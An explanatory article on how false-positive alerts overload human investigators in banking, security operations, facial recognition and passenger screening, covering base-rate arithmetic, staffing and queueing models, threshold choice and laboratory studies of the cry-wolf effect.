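# Human checking of automated alerts: how false positives overwhelm investigators in surveillance systems

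## What alert systems do and why people check their alerts

An automated alert system is software that scans a stream of records and issues an alert for each one that may need a person's attention. Banks use these systems to monitor payments, hospitals to monitor patients' vital signs, police forces to check faces passing a camera, and companies to monitor traffic on their computer networks. In most of these settings, an alert leads to verification, in which a person looks at the evidence and decides whether the alert is right and worth acting on. Anyone who does this is an investigator, whether their job title is analyst, nurse, officer or caseworker.

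Automated scanning is easier to expand than human checking. A bank can scan ten times as many payments by adding computers, but each alert still takes an investigator's time. Many alerts are false positives, meaning that what the software looked for was not there. Staff who can't keep up with these may check real cases late, carelessly, or not at all.

### One alert from start to finish

American banking regulators have written down the whole path of an alert about money laundering. In FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a guide for the examiners who inspect banks under the Bank Secrecy Act, they tell examiners to pick an alert and follow it from beginning to end. (FFIEC is the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, a joint body of the regulators.)

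The software first reads records of deposits, withdrawals, transfers and cash-machine transactions. It then applies a set of rules, or computes a score for how far the activity departs from the customer's own history or from that of similar customers. It raises an alert when the result crosses a threshold. A crude rule flags anyone who moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Launderers know this and stay just under that amount, so banks add rules for repeated amounts between, say, $7,000 and $10,000. The bank sets each threshold, and a lower one catches more launderers but also flags more people who have done nothing wrong.

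The alert then joins a queue. When investigators open it, they mostly look for context that the rule did not use, such as the customer's occupation, their other accounts or press reports about them. An odd deposit may turn out to be an inheritance or the proceeds of a house sale, and FFIEC lists both as legitimate events that can trigger a flag. The investigator writes up a conclusion, and a decision maker, sometimes a committee, determines whether the bank will file a suspicious activity report with the government. The regulators call this decision "an inherently subjective judgment". They do not ask the bank to prove a crime, which is the job of law enforcement, so the bank may close its file without learning whether the alert was right.

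Besides filing a report or closing an alert, an analyst can keep watching the account. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes software that looks for money mules, people whose accounts pass on criminal money. In its first month of live use, the software sent 302 alerts to three full-time analysts. The analysts reported that some flagged accounts with only small transactions were worth watching for a few weeks, because such accounts often turned into mule accounts within that time.

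In the last stage, results feed back into the software. Bank managers are supposed to test their thresholds periodically and adjust them. In computer security, the feedback can be more direct. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes workflows in which investigators' decisions shape both the detection rules and the filters that remove likely false positives.

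### Why a person is in the chain

The most common reason people check alerts is that they have context the software lacks. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for intrusions. Of the 20 surveyed, 18 agreed that automated systems cannot detect and assess possible security events alone. The interviewees gave concrete examples, so the claim does not rest only on practitioners' opinions about their own jobs. One team's customer sold a piece of furniture described as a "drop table", and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because the same words form a command that deletes data. Another team investigated a surge of strange traffic that came from a newly installed security tool nobody had told them about. In both cases somebody in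 the organisation knew the explanation, but it was not in the data the software scanned.

Software can now fetch some of this context. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested AIDA, an AI agent that looks up records, closes the alerts it rates as harmless with high confidence, and sends others to human analysts. On 1,247 alerts, it missed seven attacks, far fewer than the approaches it was compared with.

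People also check alerts because acting on a false one can do harm that is hard to undo. Where a mistake does little harm, organisations let software act alone. Yang, Chen and colleagues report in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* that a router at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility in Illinois, handles about 45% of network alerts by automatically blocking suspicious addresses. An administrator can unblock an address, but stopping a person in the street is harder to undo. SW Londoner reports that London police held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes over a facial recognition match. They demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents. The officers were the human check on that match, so human checking does not guarantee a quick correction.

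The Metropolitan Police gives a more favourable account. Its *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports that trained officers review every alert before acting, and that none of the 12 false alerts in a year led to an arrest. False alerts may still affect some groups more than others. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight in ten of the false alerts in the force's 2025 report involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, though the force said this imbalance was not statistically significant in so small a sample.

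The law sometimes requires people to check alerts. European Union countries screen airline bookings for possible terrorists and serious criminals, and *Directive (EU) 2016/681 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires a person to review every automated match before the screening unit passes it on to the police. When a human rights group challenged the scheme, the Court of Justice of the European Union noted in its 2022 judgment that reviewers had found at least five out of six people matched by the software in 2018 and 2019 to be wrong matches. The judges let the scheme stand, but held that its suitability "essentially depends" on that review working properly. The EDPB, the EU's data protection board, advises in its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) that passengers should get enough information to question the lawfulness of both the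 automated match and the human review.

The EU's AI Act goes further for systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features. *Article 14* bars organisations from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A large exception covers policing, migration, border control and asylum, where the rule does not apply if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

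Finally, checking alerts helps developers improve detectors. Investigators mark alerts as right or wrong, and developers use these labels to adjust rules or train new software. Missed cases can also help, if they are discovered. At the Illinois centre, an intruder took over a user's account and mined cryptocurrency on the centre's servers without setting off a network alert. After the incident was discovered by other means, the staff wrote a rule for that behaviour, and the rule later caught someone else doing the same.

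### The four outcomes and the rates built on them

Each item the software scans ends up in one of four groups. In an invented example, a bank scans 10,000 accounts, and 50 of them belong to launderers.

| | Laundering | No laundering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 true positives | 100 false positives | 140 |
| No alert | 10 false negatives | 9,850 true negatives | 9,860 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

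Suppose software scans 10,000 accounts, 50 of which are real cases, and flags 40 of the real cases along with 100 harmless accounts. The base rate is the share of all accounts that are real cases, 50 of 10,000, or 0.5%. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the software flags, 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless accounts that it flags, 100 of 9,950, or about 1%. Precision, which medical writers call positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that are right, 40 of 140, or about 29%. Most alerts can be wrong even when the false-positive rate is 1%, because harmless accounts greatly outnumber real cases.

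Investigators see only the top row of the table, so their checks can show how precise the software is but can't reveal the ten launderers in the row below, who triggered no alert. Estimating sensitivity requires other evidence, such as victims' reports or a deliberate search. In Illinois, Yang and colleagues had reports on 11 successful attacks from the years their alert data covered. Four had triggered no network alerts, and the centre learned of them from users or through other channels.

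Writers use the phrase "false alarm rate" for several of these quantities, which causes a lot of confusion. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) it means the false-positive rate, although the paper argues that false positives as a share of everything scanned would be more useful for predicting workload. Elsewhere it means the share of alerts that are wrong, which is 71% in the table. Ndichu and colleagues define the false-positive rate itself differently, as the share of harmless alerts that an investigator mistakes for malicious ones, so their rate measures the investigator's errors rather than the detector's.

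London's facial recognition has two very different false alert rates, both correct, because one is a share of faces scanned and the other is a share of alerts. The 2025 report gave a rate of 0.0003% of the more than three million faces scanned. SW Londoner gives 0.56% of alerts for 2025, down from 87.5% in 2020. An officer deciding whether to trust the next alert needs the share of alerts that are false, though someone walking past the camera may care more about the share of faces.

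### Five kinds of unproductive alert

People who complain of "false alarms" are often talking about several different things.

A **false** alert is one where the thing looked for was absent, as with the furniture sales.

An alert is **unconfirmed** when the check finds no proof either way. If officers respond to a gunshot sensor's alert and find no casings or witnesses, somebody may still have fired a gun.

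An **unactionable** alert may well be true but lacks information the investigator needs. In the Illinois data, some alerts about network scanning left out the address of the machine under attack because the system had merged many events into one notice. Investigators who work for outside customers face a related problem when a customer will not share the logs needed to resolve an alert.

A **duplicate** alert reports an event already in the queue. In November 2021 an attacker broke into a database server at the Illinois centre and used it to probe other machines. The break-in set off 1,101 alerts, 1,069 of them about login attempts. Merging duplicates can greatly shrink a queue, and *SherAgent* (2026) reports that filtering and deduplication together cut thousands of raw alerts a day to hundreds.

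The last kind is **true but trivial**, meaning the software correctly found what its rule described, but nobody needs to do anything. Security staff call many of these benign triggers. For instance, a rule may flag every computer with an outdated version of Java in a company that has knowingly kept old versions. An organisation's scans of its own network for weaknesses also trigger rules meant for intruders. Failed attacks can belong here too, although some teams want to know about them.

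The share of alerts counted as false depends heavily on where we draw these boundaries. Yang and colleagues linked about 0.01% of the Illinois alerts to successful attacks. Of the alerts from 2020 to 2022, about 27% came from failed attempts and 49% were benign triggers. The researchers could not classify the remaining 24%, even with help from the centre's own staff. If only alerts from successful attacks count as correct, about 99.99% are false. If alerts from failed attempts also count as correct, the figure falls to about 73%. If an alert is correct whenever the rule matched what its author meant it to match, at most about 24% are false.

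An investigator told Alahmadi and colleagues that 99% of the alarms were false positives and that staff "still have to look at them", a remark that gave their study its title. The researchers concluded that most of these alarms were benign triggers. They studied the question partly because another team's earlier interviews had found that false positives didn't trouble security staff. That finding is easier to understand if the two groups meant different things by "false positive".

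So comparing a security team's published 99% with the five in six from European passenger screening does not show which detector is worse. The reader would first need to know what each source counted as a correct alert, whether it counted repeats separately, and how it classified cases nobody could resolve. Precision figures have the same problem. Counting every alert separately would record 1,101 successes for the Illinois software from that one break-in.

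These distinctions matter less for the investigator's workload, though. A benign trigger can take as long to check as a false alert, and sometimes longer, because the investigator has to find out why the activity was legitimate.

### What happens when the queue is full

Capacity is the number of alerts that the available staff can check properly in a given time. In the *SherAgent* user study, analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes for a single high-severity alert. Alerts beyond capacity form a backlog, and someone has to do triage, deciding which to check first and which to leave.

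The simplest effect is delay, which can be hard to see from outside because official deadlines do not always start when the software raises the alert. American banks generally have 30 days to file a suspicious activity report, but according to the FFIEC, that period begins only after someone has reviewed the transaction and judged it suspicious. Regulators expect the review within a "reasonable" time but do not set a number of days. An alert could therefore wait in a backlog for weeks and still lead to a report that is filed on time.

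Staff may instead keep up by checking each alert less carefully. Some security centres encourage this by judging investigators on how many cases they close. Ndichu and colleagues propose measuring the damage by how much investigators' accuracy falls over a shift. They also define an uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody gives a decision, and treat both measures as signs of alert fatigue. The term is clearer if it covers only slower or less careful responses after exposure to many alerts that needed no action. A high uninvestigated rate can also result from a shortage of staff, since even a rested investigator with 500 alerts and time for 50 will skip most of them.

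Teams can also keep alerts out of the queue by writing an exception for a noisy rule or switching the rule off. This is sensible when the alerts are worthless, but a broad exception will also hide a real case that looks the same. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules.

Some of these responses are easier to detect than others. A late check shows up in the timestamps and a skipped alert stays open in the log, but a hurried check can look just like a careful one, and a suppressed alert may leave no record. Managers can also keep up with alerts by moving people from other work. In security centres, this takes time away from searching for intruders the software has not flagged, and the alert log does not show which intruders were missed as a result.

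## The arithmetic of false positives and limited staff

Suppose a payment company's software scans 1,000,000 transactions a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. It flags 95% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest transactions. That produces 95 correct alerts and about 5,000 false ones each day, so about 98% of the alerts are false. The company will need about 142 people to check them all, and it will miss more frauds if it employs fewer.

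### From base rate to precision

In this invented company, 100 of the 1,000,000 daily transactions are fraudulent, a base rate of 0.01%. The software flags 95 of the 100 frauds. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,900 honest transactions, or about 5,000. Investigators therefore receive about 5,095 alerts a day, and precision, the share of alerts that are real frauds, is 95 divided by 5,095, or about 1.9%.

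Bayes' rule, the standard formula for working out how likely something is once some evidence is in, gives the same answer for any detector. If b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of all transactions that the software flags correctly, and the denominator is that share plus the share it flags wrongly. When b is tiny, 1 − b is almost 1, so precision depends mostly on how f compares with b. In the example, f is fifty times b, and there are about 53 false alerts for each true one.

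Reducing false positives would improve precision much more than catching more fraud. A detector that caught all 100 frauds would raise precision only from 1.9% to 2.0%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 3.7%. For half the alerts to be correct, the software could wrongly flag only 95 honest transactions a day, or about one in 10,500.

### Axelsson's argument

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, brought this reasoning to computer security. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result without considering how common the condition is. Axelsson's example is a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because about 100 healthy people test positive for each sick person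 who does.

Axelsson imagined a small computer network with a couple of dozen users, one security officer and 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each leaves traces in about ten records, so 20 records in a million are evidence of an attack. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 means only 66% of alerts are right. If it catches a more realistic 70%, the figure is 58%. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alerts are right, even if the detector misses nothing. If each group of ten records counts as one event, the officer would get 100 false alerts a day and at most two true ones. One person might manage to look at 102 alerts, but Axelsson expected that by this point "no one will care less when the alarm goes off".

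So the argument combines a calculation with a claim about people. The calculation is sound given its inputs. The claim about people had much less behind it in 2000. Axelsson knew of no experiments with security staff and relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and steel mills, which suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its alerts are false. (Laboratory experiments have since measured how people's responses change.)

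Axelsson also compared the 1-in-100,000 requirement with published tests of detectors. Several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, but a few came close, including the best performer in an evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA. Axelsson concluded that nobody had yet shown whether detectors could meet the requirement in practice.

Axelsson acknowledged that the choice of what to count is a weak point. Suppose the software judged each of 24 users once a day instead of judging every event. If the two intrusions involve different accounts, the base rate rises to 8%, and about 90% of the alerts from a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would be correct. But a 1% false-positive rate is harder to achieve when each judgment covers a user's whole day, because something innocent is more likely to look odd among some 40,000 records.

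Applying a false-positive rate to very small units of data produces absurd staffing estimates. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* applied a rate of 0.37% to individual packets, the small chunks in which data crosses a network. At about 120 million packets an hour, a traffic figure published in 2011, this gave 443,000 false alerts an hour. If each analyst could check 12 alerts an hour, nearly 37,000 analysts would have to be on duty at once. The calculation is more useful as an argument against judging packets one by one than as a staffing forecast, and the paper accepts that the problem is smaller for software that judges whole sessions. But the base rate still matters in practice. More than two decades after Axelsson's paper, Ndichu and colleagues describe it as a primary driver of alert fatigue.

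### From alerts to staff

If a check takes ten minutes and an investigator spends six hours a day on alerts, one person can check 36 alerts a day. Checking 5,095 alerts a day would therefore take 141.5 investigators, which rounds up to 142.

With 120 investigators, the company can check 4,320 alerts a day, leaving about 775 unchecked. If 40 of the 120 are trainees who work at half speed, the 80 experienced investigators check 2,880 alerts and the trainees check 720, leaving about 1,495 unchecked, almost twice as many.

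The ten-minute figure is the least certain number in this calculation. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI tools in security centres, reports that there is no standard way to measure the work an alert takes. Most industry figures record elapsed time instead, which includes time spent waiting, so an alert that needs five minutes of work can be recorded as taking more than an hour. The company would need 71 investigators if each check took five minutes and about 283 if it took twenty.

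*From Hype to ROI* also assumes, based on practitioners' experience, that 20% of the effort goes on triage, 50% on analysis and 30% on documentation. If the same split held for the payment company, software that took over all the documentation would shorten each check to seven minutes and reduce the staff needed to about 100.

Such savings help only at the slowest stage. *Constraint Migration* (Phetmanee, 2026) models security work as a series of stages, each with its own capacity, and proves that the whole process can never move faster than its slowest stage. If two stages tie for slowest, speeding up only one of them doesn't speed up the process. A bank whose committee can decide 20 cases a day will still decide 20 after it buys faster detection software.

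### How many real cases the company finds

A fraud gets all the way through only if the software flags it, somebody checks the alert, and that person recognises the fraud. This gives a chain formula:

sensitivity of the whole = detector's sensitivity × share of alerts checked × investigator's sensitivity

The 120 experienced investigators check 85% of the queue. If they pick alerts at random and recognise 80% of the real cases they check, a company with a 95% sensitive detector finds about 64 of its 100 frauds (0.95 × 0.85 × 0.80). The software misses five, another 14 or 15 are in alerts that nobody opens, and investigators wrongly dismiss about 16. With the 40 trainees, the total found drops to 54, even if trainees are as accurate as everyone else. Hiring enough people to check every alert would raise the total to 76, and further hiring would not increase it.

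Strictly, the middle term is the share of *true* alerts that investigators check. If they choose alerts at random, this equals the share of all alerts they check, but good triage can make it much higher. Suppose the team uses the software's scores to leave the 775 least suspicious alerts until last, and these include only five of the 95 true alerts. Investigators then see 90 real cases and recognise 72. With perfect triage they would recognise 76, the same number as with full staffing.

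Triage matters far more when a team is severely understaffed. Twelve investigators can check 432 alerts a day. If they picked alerts at random, they would find about six frauds. If a ranking put half the true alerts among the first 432, they would find 38. Triage can also do worse than chance, for instance if investigators start with the alerts that are quickest to close and the real cases take longest.

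Instead of skipping alerts, the 120 investigators could check all 5,095 by spending about eight and a half minutes on each. This would find more fraud as long as they still recognised more than 68% of the real cases they saw. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on human review of AI output in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, measures the shortage of reviewer time with a coverage ratio, which is the time available divided by the time needed to review everything properly. The payment company's ratio is 0.85.

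The chain formula also leaves out honest customers. Only 1.9% of the alerts an investigator opens are real, so even a small error rate in reviewing them affects many legitimate payments. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of fraud checks on Brazil's instant-payment system Pix, assumes that analysts wrongly refuse 3% of the legitimate payments they review. At that rate, the payment company's investigators would wrongly confirm 127 of the roughly 4,240 false alerts they check. They would correctly confirm 64 frauds, so two-thirds of the customers whose payments they stop would have done nothing wrong.

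### Why waits grow before everyone is busy

Utilisation is the rate at which alerts arrive divided by capacity. With 142 investigators, the payment company runs at 99.7% utilisation. This is enough staff on average, but a queue still forms because alerts arrive unevenly and some checks take longer than others.

The simplest case is one investigator with one queue, where alerts arrive at random and the length of a check varies randomly around its average. (The usual model assumes that however long the current check has lasted, the expected time remaining is the same.) A new alert has to wait for all the alerts ahead of it and then for its own check. If there are on average L alerts ahead and a check takes S minutes, the total time is W = S × (L + 1). In the long run L also equals the number of alerts arriving per minute multiplied by W, since each one stays for W minutes. The arrival rate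 multiplied by S is the utilisation, so W = S + utilisation × W, which rearranges to

average time from arrival to finished check = service time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

If a check takes ten minutes, the average time to clear an alert, including time in the queue, is 50 minutes at 80% utilisation, 200 minutes at 95%, and 1,000 minutes, or nearly three six-hour working days, at 99%. Raising utilisation from 80% to 99% gets about a quarter more work out of the investigator but makes alerts take twenty times as long on average.

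This happens because an investigator with nothing to do at ten o'clock can't save those minutes for when six alerts arrive at eleven. With little slack, each burst takes a long time to clear, and the next often arrives before it has. The formula gives long-run averages, so a team that spends one afternoon at 99% will not see waits of 1,000 minutes. Less variation in how long checks take also shortens waits. If every check took exactly ten minutes, the wait before a check began would halve.

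Alerts wait much less time when investigators share a queue. If ten investigators each have a separate queue and work at 95% utilisation, an alert waits on average 190 minutes before its check begins. If they share one queue, the standard formula for several servers gives a wait of about 17 minutes with the same staff and alerts, because no one sits idle while a colleague has alerts waiting. Rules that reserve certain alerts for certain people, such as those who read a particular language, undo some of this benefit.

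Large pooled teams can therefore run close to full capacity. With the company's 142 investigators, an alert would wait only about 20 minutes on average. But the team has so little spare capacity that if one person calls in sick, the other 141 can check only 5,076 of the 5,095 alerts that arrive each day.

Above 100% utilisation, the backlog keeps growing, so the average wait never stabilises. With 120 experienced investigators, the company is at 118%, and the backlog grows by 775 alerts a day. After 20 working days it contains 15,500 alerts, more than three and a half days' work for the whole team. If the company then expanded to 150 people, they could check only 305 alerts a day beyond the new arrivals, so clearing the backlog would take another 51 working days. Someone who wants to hide a real case can also overload the team on purpose by setting off large numbers of harmless alerts.

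Many alerts lose their value long before a backlog gets that old. A Brazilian bank can hold a suspicious Pix payment for 30 minutes by day and 60 at night. In the simulation by Zeimarani and colleagues, a payment still waiting when the hold ends goes through. The simulation produced enough alerts to occupy about five analysts. With a fixed threshold, 2% of alerts expired with six analysts, 19% with five, 59% with four and 77% with three.

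Simple subtraction would give much smaller losses, about 20% with four analysts and 40% with three. The simulated losses are probably higher because analysts take the oldest alert first, so many checks begin too close to the deadline to finish in time. Shift timing also affected losses, with 2% of alerts expiring when six analysts' hours followed the daily pattern of alerts and 52% when the same hours were spread evenly over the day. Zeimarani and colleagues assumed the length and accuracy of reviews, so these percentages illustrate how deadlines and overload interact but don't predict any real bank's losses.

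### Choosing a threshold when staff numbers are fixed

A lower threshold makes the detector more sensitive, but whether it catches more real cases depends on what happens to the extra alerts. The table shows four possible settings for the payment company, with invented but plausible rates. The company has 120 experienced investigators, who check alerts at random and recognise 80% of the real cases they check.

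| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Alerts a day | Share checked | Frauds found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 60% | 0.05% | 560 | 100% | 48 |
| High | 90% | 0.4% | 4,090 | 100% | 72 |
| Original | 95% | 0.5% | 5,095 | 85% | 64 |
| Low | 99% | 2% | 20,097 | 21% | 17 |

The company finds the fewest frauds at the most sensitive setting. It does best with the high threshold, which leaves a little capacity unused, and a setting that produced exactly 4,320 alerts might do slightly better.

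Once the queue exceeds capacity, the number of real cases found equals capacity × precision × the investigator's sensitivity. Capacity is fixed, so lowering the alert threshold finds fewer real cases whenever it lowers precision. It nearly always does, because the software scored the extra alerts as less suspicious. Phetmanee proves that if precision stays constant as alerts increase, the number of real cases found stops rising once the queue reaches capacity, and that if precision falls, the number found falls too. The common warning that more alerts mean fewer discoveries therefore holds only if precision falls.

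The harm from extra alerts also depends on investigators picking alerts at random or in order of arrival. If they always start with the highest score, the extra alerts go to the bottom of the list and only make the backlog look worse.

Ryu and Rhee (2008), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems Under a Resource Constraint*, criticised earlier models for assuming that a security officer answers every alert without delay, an assumption that makes a detector look more valuable than it is. They instead choose the detector's threshold and the officer's inspection capacity together. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) starts with the number of alerts that operators can handle, one a minute in its example, and calculates a threshold to match. On test data, that threshold produced 0.64 alerts a minute, and a version that adjusted itself as data came in produced 0.43.

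When some work reaches a team without an alert, flagging more cases than the team can handle can be better than filling its capacity exactly. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, give an example with 100 people whose potential benefit from a service is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Of those the software flags, 60% ask for the service, and of those it does not flag, 10% ask anyway. There are 20 places, which go to applicants at random. Flagging the top 20 people produces exactly 20 requests and a total benefit of 14.0. Flagging the top 30 produces 25 requests, but the benefit rises to 14.2 because flagged people take places from some unflagged people who would benefit less. Flagging the top 40 brings the benefit back to 14.0. The gain is tiny in this example, but the same thing could happen in a police unit that handles both software alerts and reports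 from the public.

A badly chosen threshold can do much more harm. In a simulation based on sepsis warnings from eight New York hospitals, Chan and colleagues found that commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the best threshold's benefit. They also compared two prediction models by AUC, a standard accuracy score that covers every possible threshold. The model with the lower score, 0.806 against 0.826, could deliver up to 22.8% more benefit when each ran at its best threshold. A hospital can use only a narrow range of thresholds, so a model's performance outside that range does not help its patients.

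A threshold can also move during the day. Zeimarani and colleagues tested a rule that raises the threshold as the queue grows. With three analysts, 12% of alerts expired under this rule, compared with 77% under a fixed threshold, and the share of victims' money stopped before payment rose from 24% to 40%. But total losses were almost the same under both rules, because the fixed rule caught more of the money later, when criminals tried to move it on. With six analysts, the fixed rule did better. It also blocked the most suspicious payments automatically, and with enough staff, sending fewer alerts brought little benefit.

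*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* leaves the detector unchanged and proposes "waiting-time policies", a middle course between acting on every signal, which is expensive when most are false, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless.

### When overload drives people out

So far the number of investigators has been fixed. If overload makes people quit, a temporary shortage can become permanent.

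Suppose the payment company hires three investigators a month and in normal times loses 2% of its team a month. A team of 150, which can check 5,400 alerts a day, then stays the same size because three people leave and three arrive each month. Now suppose the monthly departure rate rises by one percentage point for every ten percentage points of utilisation above 100%. If the team has dropped to 120, utilisation is 118% and 3.8% of staff, or between four and five people, leave each month, while only three replace them. The remaining staff face a heavier load, so departures speed up, and after a year there are about 91 investigators and more than 1,800 unchecked alerts a day.

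With these numbers, the tipping point is about 139 investigators. A team above that size grows back towards 150, while a smaller one keeps shrinking. A short surge in alerts can therefore do lasting damage. If alerts rise by 20% for four months, a team of 150 falls to 141 and recovers once the surge ends. If the surge lasts five months, the team falls to 138 and keeps shrinking even after alerts return to normal, though slowly at first.

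These results depend on how strongly overload affects departures. If the effect were a tenth as strong, hiring would outpace departures at any team size and the team would always recover. Interviews and surveys of investigators could help establish its actual strength. The model also ignores that new recruits work more slowly, which would worsen the decline, and that fatigue can reduce reviewers' effective capacity even if nobody leaves, according to *Flow-by-Flow*. Managers who notice the problem, however, can hire faster or raise the alert threshold, and either would stop the cycle of overload and departures.

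### What the models leave out

The calculations give equal weight to every real case, but a team that finds 64 small frauds and misses one enormous one has done worse than the chain formula suggests. The calculations also use a fixed 80% for an investigator's sensitivity, regardless of workload or how many false alerts came before. Even without fatigue, that figure may be too high if it comes from a training exercise, because a real fraud that barely crossed the threshold is probably harder to recognise than a textbook one.

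In another respect, the formula is too pessimistic, because it assumes one alert per real case. The break-in at the Illinois computing centre set off 1,101. If investigators check 85% of alerts and recognise 80% of real cases, they have a 68% chance of catching a fraud from any one alert. If a fraud triggers two alerts and the checks are independent, the chance of catching it rises to about 90%. Repeated alerts also lengthen the queue, so a team has to decide how many are worth keeping.

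Some evidence suggests that queueing models describe real security work. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) used one to estimate the size and workload of teams from event times alone, with errors typically between 4% and 9%. However, its data came from software vulnerabilities and IT support tickets, which, unlike payment alerts, may wait for days without becoming less important.

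Reviewers may also stop working through the queue, which the models do not account for. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes reviewers who faced thousands of alerts a day about unusual health data, gave up on them, and went back to searching the data by hand, guided by intuition and the news. They missed important events, especially in smaller regions. Part of the problem was that on days with few alerts, they could not tell whether public health was calm or the system was badly calibrated.

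## Laboratory experiments on people who respond to unreliable alarms

Axelsson expected staff to stop caring about alerts from a system that was nearly always wrong. Psychologists have tested this by giving people a job to do, interrupting them with alerts of known precision and counting the responses. People ignore many alerts from such a system, but far fewer when they have a quick way to check each one. Other experiments suggest that even people who examine the evidence miss a larger share of real cases when those cases are rare.

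### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is a weaker response to alerts after a run of false ones. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied it in the 1980s by threatening volunteers with electric shocks and measuring their fear and their efforts to protect themselves. In one experiment, three successive warnings gave people three minutes to act, and most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. These volunteers faced the threat themselves, whereas investigators check alerts about somebody else's money or network.

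*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) describes an experiment closer to an investigator's situation. In it, 138 undergraduates worked on a demanding coordination task while aircraft cockpit alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true, interrupted them. About 90% of the students answered roughly the same share of alarms as were true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% answered all or none. In the dissertation behind the paper, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect* (1993), Bliss also found that the alarm's importance and the main task's difficulty had modest effects on response rates.

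Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alerts from false ones. Suppose 25% of alerts are true, and ignoring a true alert is as bad as answering a false one. A person who ignores every alert is right 75% of the time. A person who matches probabilities by answering a random 25% of alerts is right only 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75), and still misses three-quarters of the real events.

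### When people can check an alert

Bliss's students had to decide how to respond to alarms while busy with another task, whereas verification is investigators' main job, and this difference changes the results a good deal. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments in which 256 students played operators at a chemical plant. Software inspected containers of the finished product, caught 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers kept these rates fixed and changed only how many containers were bad, so that precision was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% for different groups. Students also did arithmetic to order chemicals, and earned points for both jobs.

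In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alert. By the second half of the session, students whose alerts were right 10% of the time acted on about 16% of them, while those whose alerts were right 70% or 90% of the time acted on almost all. Individual students behaved very differently from one another, though the averages looked like probability matching. Of the 35 students whose alerts were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered practically all.

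Ignoring alerts that were mostly false was a sensible way to earn points in this experiment, and it left more time for arithmetic. The researchers had also told the students exactly how often the software was wrong. People who rarely respond to alerts may therefore have worked out that answering isn't worthwhile, rather than being fed up with the system or having misjudged it.

In the second experiment, 80 students could use a check that took about eight seconds and always showed the right answer. The cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared. Of the 32 students whose alerts had 10% or 30% precision, only two ignored more than half of their alerts in the second half of the session. Most students kept checking almost everything, although Manzey and colleagues had expected people to stop when 90% of alerts were false. Students whose alerts had 10% precision made the right decision on 98% of them.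 The checking reduced how much students got done in the other task. Those whose alerts were right half the time or less completed about 61 chemical orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

Making the check slower had little effect. In the third experiment, a check took about 14 seconds, and only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alerts. Adding a third task in the fourth experiment had more effect. Students whose alerts had 10% precision ignored most of them, and three of these 12 students ignored more than 90%. At 30% precision, students with the third task still checked most alerts.

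These results suggest that false positives do much less harm when investigators have time to check them, and that the cry-wolf effect returns when investigators are overloaded. But participants could get a perfect answer in eight seconds, whereas an investigator may spend ten minutes on an alert and still not know whether it was right. That makes it more tempting to ignore the next one.

### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

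An alert system also gives information when it stays silent. In papers from 2001 and 2004, Meyer distinguished compliance (acting on an alert) from reliance (doing nothing while there is no alert). Meyer expected false positives to reduce compliance and missed cases to reduce reliance. Some evidence fits this. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, student pilots complied less as alerts became more prone to false alarms, and did better at their other task.

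Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, which suggests the two are not so separate. Manzey and colleagues did not see this effect on reliance in their own experiments, but they had not designed them to look for it. The public health reviewers who went back to searching by hand seem to fit Dixon and colleagues' result better, since they had stopped relying on the software altogether.

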